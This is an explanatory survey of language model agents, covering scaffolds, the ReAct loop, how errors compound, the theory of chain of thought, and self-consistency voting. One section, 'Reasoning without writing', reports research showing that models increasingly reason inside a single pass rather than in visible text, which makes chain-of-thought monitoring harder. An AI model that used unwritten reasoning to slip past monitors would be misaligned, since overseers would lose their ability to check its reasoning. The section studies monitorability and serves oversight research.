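# Planning, self-critique, chain of thought and self-consistency as limits on what language model agents can do

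## What a language model agent is and what surrounds the model

A language model agent is a computer program that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling a language model, carrying out the actions the model proposes and feeding the results back to it. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests are the most familiar kind. An agent consists of the model, which is a neural network whose parameters stay fixed during use, and ordinary software that builds the model's inputs, runs its tools and determines what happens to its outputs. Researchers call this software a scaffold, and engineers often call it a harness.

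### The model

A language model produces text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. In one forward pass, the network runs once over its input and gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call.

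Training compute is the computation used to set a network's parameters before release, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished network. Inference compute grows with every token the model writes and every additional call to the model. A scaffold cannot change the trained parameters, but it determines how much inference compute a task gets and how that compute is used.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning that they retain nothing between calls. Anything that should affect the next call has to be in the prompt, the text that the scaffold supplies. Even the simplest agent therefore needs a program to keep its history.

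### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop its familiar form. Most earlier work had models either reason in writing or choose actions, but ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") alternates the two. The model writes a thought and then an action, the environment returns an observation, and the scaffold appends all three to the text the model reads in the next round. Formally, ReAct expands the agent's set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an action from L. It does not affect the outside world or return an observation, but it changes the context for the model's next step.

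Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs a loop of this kind. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows the loop through a small job in which a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

1. The scaffold assembles the prompt. It contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools (one of them runs shell commands), the agent's permissions, the current folder and, last, the user's request.
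2. The model writes some reasoning and then, in place of an answer, a tool call: a request to run the command that prints the README.
3. The scaffold runs the command and appends the reasoning, the call and the file's contents to the prompt.
4. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer prompt. The model can now draw on the file's contents, and may ask for another tool, for instance to write the diagram into the file.
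5. The rounds continue until the model produces a message to the user with no tool call in it. The scaffold then hands control back.

When a user replies to an agent, the next prompt includes the whole history along with the reply. The prompt keeps growing, and a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each round sends all the earlier text again, so the total text sent rises with the square of the number of rounds. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets OpenAI's servers reuse most of the earlier computation.

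Yao and colleagues tested how much the written thoughts add by running Google's PaLM-540B model with and without them on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. With the best of six prompts, the model completed 71% of the games when it wrote thoughts and 45% when it only acted. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 40% and 30%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia passages, the loop scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4% for written reasoning without tools. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the sampled failures without tools and none of those with them. But the loop also introduced a new kind of failure, in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

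*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problem. In its experiments, even replacing a word with a synonym affected performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that interleaved thoughts improve planning, but not to using a loop, since a model needs some loop to act at all.

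ReAct is a very simple design. Sumers and colleagues offer a framework for describing more complex agents, called CoALA, which borrows its vocabulary from older symbolic AI systems such as Soar that matched if-then rules against a store of current facts. CoALA describes an agent by its memory, its actions and how it makes decisions. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current cycle. Long-term memory may be episodic (past experience), semantic (facts) or procedural (the model's weights and the agent's code). Some actions interact with the outside world, while others operate on memory: retrieval reads from long-term memory, learning writes to it, and reasoning updates working memory. In each cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them against each other, then selects one and carries it out. In CoALA's terms, ReAct has no long-term memory and proposes actions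 without evaluating alternatives.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) says CoALA has become the standard reference on agent memory, but objects that it applies the same rules for updating and forgetting to lasting facts and passing experiences. More broadly, CoALA's vocabulary for describing agents is not a method for choosing which one to build. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) observes that practitioners seldom search the space of designs and rely largely on folk intuition, manual design or luck. If so, there may be much better scaffolds that nobody has tried.

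### AutoGPT

Agent loops became famous in April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 launched, through two open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. The user stated a goal, GPT-4 broke it into subtasks, and the program worked through them with little human help. Fortune (2023) said that BabyAGI could plan and carry out a campaign to grow a Twitter following. By April 21, less than a month after its release, AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

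AutoGPT usually failed. Chatterjee reported in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* that many developers found it unfit for production use, and that it often looped for long periods without producing a result. Developers attributed this to poor memory, saying the program repeated subtasks because it had no usable record of what it had already done. Yao and colleagues had seen the same kind of repetition in their much shorter tasks.

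AutoGPT's failures could have come from the scaffold around GPT-4 or from GPT-4 itself. *On AutoGPT*, a commentary on the excitement about the program, pointed to "tons of tinkering" still to do at many levels, which would make the scaffold the weak part. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) credits the models for the later agents that worked. It says reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, made agentic models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 possible.

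### Three limits

Most scaffolding tries to lift one of three limits.

A single forward pass does a limited amount of computation, however hard the question. A network can return 21 for 3 × 7 from what it has stored, but finding the remainder when one 300-digit number is divided by another takes more steps than one pass can perform. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up numbers in a list and add them. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with some 670 billion parameters, could not reliably handle more than six numbers at once. Chain of thought addresses this limit by having the model write out intermediate reasoning, which spreads the work over many passes.

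Errors accumulate over a long task. Planning, voting among several sampled answers, self-critique, and outside checks such as test suites are meant to make errors less frequent or to catch them.

The history of a long task outgrows the model's finite context window. Scaffolds handle this by replacing the history with a summary (compaction), keeping notes in external files, and using teams of agents that each have their own window.

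These remedies interfere with one another. Written reasoning uses up space in the context window, and a summary that omits or distorts a detail introduces a new error.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole. The chance of success is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37%. At 99.9% per step it is 90%. In general, an agent with step reliability p completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues turn this round to give the longest task that an agent completes with probability s:

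H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. This gain of less than one percentage point would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied the idea to real tasks, using data from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents against the time skilled people need for the same work. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. A constant risk also implies that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length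 for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about one quarter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) puts the 80% lengths of models at a quarter to a sixth of their 50% lengths. The constant-risk model is therefore roughly right, but it overestimates agents' success rates on the shorter tasks.

The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents violate all three assumptions, so the result can be too high or too low.

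They can do worse because earlier errors make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. In practical work, such errors can be harder to notice. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that build on an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, and produce results that are internally consistent but wrong.

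Agents can do better because they sometimes notice and repair mistakes. METR read through failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely to change course after a mistake than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, also were not affected by earlier wrong answers. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of wrong answers as after a history with no errors.

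Researchers still dispute which tendency is stronger on long tasks. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that the risk of failure is constant throughout a task. This came after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that, for every model, the risk appeared to fall as the task went on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) showed that such curves cannot establish that the risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success at one hour's length, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is 50%. If the risk is constant within each task, the chances at two hours are 81% and 1%. Their average is 41%, well above the 25% predicted by squaring the one-hour average. The risk seems to decline because almost all the successes at two hours come from the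 easy tasks.

Zhao's solution is to run each task twice. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent has the same 41% chance of succeeding in both runs of a one-hour task as in a single run of a two-hour task. The matching single task would be at least two hours long if the risk fell during tasks, and at most two hours long if it rose. In the older of two METR data releases, the matching task was less than twice as long for all five frontier models, which suggests that the risk rises. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human times. Zhao's inference also relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty. The constant-risk calculation remains a useful baseline, but nobody yet knows whether a given agent will do better or worse than it predicts.

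### Model or scaffold

Researchers have not settled whether an agent is limited mainly by its model or by its scaffold. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that the scaffold often sets the limit, since the same model completes longer tasks inside a better one. They also list measuring how much each contributes to an agent's ability among the field's main unsolved measurement problems. There is also good evidence that the model sets a limit. In the running-total task, where every model received the same instructions and a complete plan, larger models kept going for many more turns.

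The boundary between model and scaffold also moves. When Yao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, it beat the 62-billion-parameter version under every prompting method they tried on HotpotQA. Behaviour that had depended on a carefully written prompt now came from the weights. A scaffold that helps one generation of models may therefore be redundant for the next. Agents will improve at the pace of training if models set the limit on what they can do, but if scaffolds set it, existing models may have abilities that a better scaffold could release suddenly. This situation is known as a capability overhang.

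## Chain of thought as extra computation

Chain of thought spreads a calculation over many forward passes. It began as a prompting technique, and the leading models are now trained to use it.

### Why written steps help

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions (a mechanism called attention) and then processes it. A layer handles all positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, a network with 100 layers can do only roughly 100 steps in one forward pass, however long the question is.

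Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row with a ball under the first, lists 20 swaps, and asks where the ball ends up. If the first four swaps are 1 with 3, 3 with 4, 2 with 5 and 4 with 2, the ball goes to position 3, then to 4, stays there, and goes to 2. Each step is easy but depends on the result of the one before. A model that answers immediately has to work through all 20 swaps in a single pass.

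A model that reasons in writing records the position after each swap, as in "3, 4, 4, 2". To produce each number, it needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap in the list. Each new token becomes input to the next pass through the network, so every layer is available again. The same network could follow 2,000 swaps this way, given enough room in its context window.

A network can also take a shortcut without writing anything down. It can merge two neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement of the five cups, and it can merge many pairs at the same time. Twenty swaps become 10 rearrangements, then 5, 3, 2 and 1, which takes five rounds. For 2,000 swaps it takes 11. A deep network has enough layers for that, but the number of rounds grows with the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can carry out.

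### What the theorems prove

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. The analysis holds the network's depth fixed and lets the input length n grow. In the cups problem, n is roughly the number of swaps.

| Steps written | For 1,000 swaps | What a transformer can solve |
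|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC⁰, which probably excludes the five-cup problem |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | At most L, which probably excludes finding a route through a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Anything a finite automaton can do, including the five-cup problem |
| Polynomial in n | For example n², or 1,000,000 | Exactly P |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. L is the class of problems that can be solved with memory proportional to log n, and P is the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as it reads each symbol. It can solve the five-cup problem by using one state for each place the ball could be.

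A few written steps add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help with. Chains that grow in proportion to the input add much more power. More generally, for anything a Turing machine (the standard formal model of a computer) can compute in t steps, there is a transformer that can compute it by writing t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can compute anything a transformer computes with t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

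Results marked "probably" in the table depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing the five-cup problem. The positive results also assume an idealised transformer. Its attention is spread equally over some positions and is zero elsewhere, a position cannot attend to itself, and the network normalises its internal values slightly more flexibly than usual. The upper limits hold with or without these changes.

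*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in terms of circuits. If a circuit of T logic gates solves a problem, a transformer can solve it in about T written steps, in effect by computing one gate at a time and writing down the result. T steps give T serial computations, whereas a single pass gives only as many as the network has layers. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve any problem in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. This class is larger than P because it allows a different circuit, and therefore a different network, for each input length.

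Li and colleagues assume that the network's numbers have fixed precision, as on real hardware, and that its width grows slightly with input length. Under these assumptions, a transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. The five-cup problem is known to be outside AC⁰, so the advantage of writing intermediate steps does not depend on an unproved conjecture here.

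The theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters. They do not show that training finds such a setting, and they leave out the errors that accumulate over a long chain. They also do not rule out a network answering the 20-swap question in a single pass, because they only apply as the list grows without limit.

Li and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. One was modular addition, which a shallow network can do because the work can be done in parallel. The other three were composing permutations (the cups problem with every cup tracked), squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit. On these three, networks needed great depth or failed completely without written steps, while all but the shallowest succeeded with them. So training can find such solutions, at least when it supplies large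 amounts of synthetic data with the right steps written out, which is far more direct instruction than a model gets from ordinary text.

### Latent reasoning

Writing steps down as tokens also loses information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas the network's internal state at each position consists of thousands of numbers. Latent reasoning feeds the internal state back into the network without turning it into text. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method published in 2025, uses the final internal state as the next input instead of a token. A looped transformer sends the states of all positions through the same layers again.

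Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, found that chain of thought and latent reasoning each have advantages. A chain of thought performs one operation at a time, so its length depends on the total number of operations. Latent reasoning can perform many operations at once, so the number of rounds depends only on the longest series of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. With the merging shortcut, a looped network could follow 20 swaps in about five rounds and 1,000 swaps in about 10, while a chain of thought would need one written step per swap.

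Chain of thought is better than latent reasoning on problems where randomness helps. Because a model samples its tokens, a chain of thought can estimate quantities that are too hard to compute exactly, such as the number of ways to colour a map so that no two neighbours match. Xu and Sato show that latent reasoning without randomness cannot handle some problems of this kind.

Xu and Sato's comparison counts rounds and tokens, not total computation. Each loop reprocesses the whole text, while each new token reuses most of the earlier work. Doing many operations at once may also take a much larger network. They argue that the waiting time is still similar because modern chips handle parallel work well. Their theorems, like the others, do not show that training finds the efficient solutions.

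### From a prompt to a training method

Researchers had models write intermediate steps before much theory explained why it helped. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to use a "scratchpad" for long calculations. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that a large enough model could write such steps without extra training. When they put eight examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt, PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 18% to 57%. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters gained little or got worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

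Later that year, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the question. This raised the accuracy of a GPT-3 model from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Evidently the model could already reason in writing without being shown examples.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation is enough to help or whether the text of the steps adds useful information. They had the model write a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning, and the dots did not help. This fits the theory, since a dot contains no intermediate result for the next pass to build on. However, Li and colleagues point to experiments in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning still helped. This suggests the examples mainly prompt the model to write its own steps.

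Those steps need not be correct either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reach the right answer to school mathematics problems through invalid written steps, and do so more often on harder problems. So a chain of thought is not a complete record of the computation. Either some of the work happens inside the forward passes, or the mistakes in the text do not affect the answer.

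Prompting can only bring out the kind of reasoning a model has picked up from its training text. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company first succeeded in going beyond this in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. The results convinced the team that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that GPT-4's skill at using chains of thought had motivated the work. The company released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

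In the basic training method, the model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts, each with its own chain of thought. A program checks only the final answers, so nobody has to grade the individual steps. Training then changes the parameters so that the tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If checking a result or starting again leads to more right answers, the model learns to do it more often.

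DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero in this way without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and published the results in January 2025. The model's accuracy on AIME, a US competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its answers also grew to thousands of tokens, although nobody had programmed it to write more. In the cups problem, the equivalent would be a model that starts writing down every position, and later goes back over the list, because attempts that do so earn more rewards.

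### How much of the gain comes from longer chains

A reasoning model can improve on its predecessor by making better use of each token or by writing more tokens. In October 2025, Ord argued that most of the gain from reinforcement learning had come from longer chains of thought. In one early comparison, the reasoning model did somewhat better than its base model when both wrote answers of the same length. It gained much more from chains about 30 times as long.

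Ord then compared two graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. With 100 times as much inference compute, accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale of compute, accuracy therefore rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with inference. By this estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves accuracy about as much as making the chains three times as long, and matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

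Reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought have very different costs. The first reasoning models cost perhaps 1% more to train than their base models, but a chain 30 times as long costs 30 times as much every time someone uses the model. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of all training compute, increasing it another tenfold makes the entire training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimated that matching one jump between GPT generations would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, and concluded that progress would increasingly have to come from longer reasoning.

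One objection is that the gain from training and the gain from longer chains cannot be fully separated. A base model that writes 30 times as much does not get the same benefit, so the longer chains are useful only because of the training. Ord acknowledges that training gave models the ability to use long chains productively. The argument about cost still holds, since users pay for the tokens whatever made them useful.

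The evidence is also thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, so Ord had to infer the scale. The later models compared may have differed in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning. Ord found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which would fit a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not published the actual figure.

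Ord's forecast also assumed that pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, had stalled. OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its models, which measures how well they predict text (lower is better). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, but that scores have improved rapidly since GPT-5.3. The long plateau supports Ord's account of the period up to late 2025, when nearly all of OpenAI's progress seems to have come from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, but the recent improvement undermines his forecast. Ord suspects that the perplexity graph's shape is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

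### What prompting for steps still adds

If a model already reasons without being asked, telling it to do so should make little difference. In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this by asking models each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, many times. Models without built-in reasoning did somewhat better on average when told to think step by step, but they became less consistent and sometimes missed questions they had otherwise answered correctly. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took 20 to 80% longer to reply.

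Written steps still matter. The instruction to write them is redundant because the model already does so. A scaffold can still influence how long a model reasons, and Ord's figures suggest that this makes a large difference on hard mathematics. The scaffold's main role is now to set how many tokens to use on a problem. It can also divide them among several separate chains and take a vote on the answers.

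### Reasoning without writing

Models can now do much more without written steps than they could until recently. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of new models before release. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models in the comparison solved problems that would take at most about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

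In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in experiments at OpenAI that models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their base models had lower perplexity. Some architecture changes also helped. draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Better pretraining therefore appears to increase what a model can do in a single pass, while reinforcement learning has mostly taught models to use many passes.

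Architecture could matter a great deal if developers adopt looped transformers, because each loop adds serial steps without producing text. Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer. Pachocki replied that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*. The same article includes a Chinese translation of Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), which argues that Astra's chains of thought are shorter because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol, a stronger model in the same family, for similar performance, though nobody attributes that difference to looping.

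If Pachocki is right, extra depth cannot by itself explain the jump from six to 40 minutes. But human working time is a poor guide to how many serial steps a problem needs. A person follows 20 swaps one by one, while a network that has learned to merge them needs five rounds. A better-trained model may have more of these shortcuts and may recognise results that a student would have to derive, but the serial computation it can do in one pass is still limited.

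A more direct measure is the longest series of dependent operations a model can perform without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into a quantity that developers could calculate and publish for each model. It would measure how much unwritten serial reasoning an architecture allows, but not how well a particular model uses it.

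## Self-consistency and choosing among many answers

When a scaffold splits its inference compute among several chains of thought, they often reach different answers, and the scaffold has to choose one. It can take a vote, which requires only the answers, or use a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a test suite or a proof checker.

### How self-consistency works

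Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the simplest form of voting.

1. The scaffold sends the model the same question k times, and each time the model writes a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. The scaffold extracts the final answers and discards the reasoning.
3. It returns the most common answer.

The chains differ because the scaffold sets the temperature above zero. Temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so all k chains would be nearly the same. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7. They expected correct chains to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones, since a sum has one right total and many wrong ones.

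In 2022, self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. A much weaker model with 20 billion parameters improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. These models reasoned in writing because the prompt contained worked examples, so the gains may not carry over to models trained to reason.

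Voting also requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two essays, or two fixes for the same bug, will almost never match word for word even if both are good. Wang and colleagues suggested that voting could extend to free text if someone found a good measure of whether two answers agree.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. In a vote among five independent samples, the right answer wins if at least three of them are correct:

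10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, taking the majority answer from five independent samples raises its accuracy to 68%, the chance that at least three of the five are right. With 101 samples, accuracy reaches about 98%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting over five samples lowers its accuracy to 32%, and voting over 101 lowers it to 2%. Extra votes make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

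When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be correct, but if it gives the same wrong answer 35% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong.

How much voting improves the score on a whole test therefore depends on how the errors are spread across the questions. In each row of this table, a model averages 60% on a test with two possible answers per question.

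| Chance of a right answer | One sample | Five votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the last two rows, the errors are correlated, meaning that if one sample gets a question wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit in the last column the modal ceiling, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. They find that voting gets close to this limit within a few dozen samples.

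Correlation also affects how much testers learn from repeated attempts. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey statistics, where a pollster learns less from several people in one household than from the same number of strangers. If attempts at the same question have correlation ρ, then n of them give as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts give about as much information as ten independent ones. The formula describes how precisely testers can measure a success rate and does not determine which answer wins a vote.

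Voting backfires on many real questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Choosing the best number of votes for each question with hindsight would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points over a single sample, though this estimate is optimistic. However, agreement among the samples did not predict which questions voting would help.

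### Voting with reasoning models

Reasoning models can still gain from voting. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared single answers with votes among 512 chains. Their tests included problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition like AIME. They also tried giving more weight to chains in which the model was confident, meaning that its probabilities were concentrated on a few possible tokens. One method weighted each vote by the chain's average confidence. Another kept only the 10% of chains with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens and took a weighted vote among those.

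| Model and test | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 72.5% |

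Weighting by average confidence added at most 0.4 points on any test. Filtering had much larger effects, adding 14 points in one case and losing four in another. It leaves fewer votes, which makes the result more exposed to mistakes that the model makes confidently. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that with 128 chains, such confidence methods mostly changed voting results only marginally.

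Any method that overrules the majority can replace right answers as well as wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts "rescues" and "regressions" separately. When its experiments used executed programs to overrule the vote, similar overall gains came with different numbers of regressions.

Large votes also take a lot of computation. Fu and colleagues needed 511 extra chains per question, or about 100 million extra tokens, to raise Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025. They cut the number of tokens used in voting by up to 84.7% by abandoning chains when confidence dropped and by stopping once enough answers agreed.

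Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more likely to match, which makes them harder to outvote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. On all five tests and at both model sizes, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

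But reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could go wrong. The share of questions where fewer than half of eight samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. These effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH-500, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 percentage points because they were already right about 95% of the time.

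Althoubi also tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, and none was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time. The study did not test keeping only the most confident chains, so it does not contradict the gains from that kind of filtering.

Voting over whole agent runs has helped less than voting over single answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), it added between zero and two points, compared with 5 to 17 in the early work. An early wrong action can send a run in the wrong direction, and several runs may make the same mistake. Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to trust the agent. For three of the four models, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points when the scaffold answered only if all three runs agreed, but this left about four questions in ten unanswered.

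### Coverage

An answer that turns up once in 100 samples will almost never win a vote. A scaffold with a reliable verifier can still find it. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is independently right with probability p, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 1%, coverage is 63% with 100 samples and over 99.99% with 1,000.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, applied repeated sampling to SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real problems from open-source software projects. Each attempt was a complete agent run. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each, and at least one of 250 attempts succeeded on 56%. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6%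 at a total cost of $10.80, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

The gap between coverage and selection was widest on mathematics problems without an automatic verifier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on a sample of the MATH test rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answers by voting, by using a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by combining the two, but the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. The model had produced a right answer to almost every problem, but these methods returned it less than half the time. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves formally that sampling can supply coverage, but that reliable selection requires further information, such as test results.

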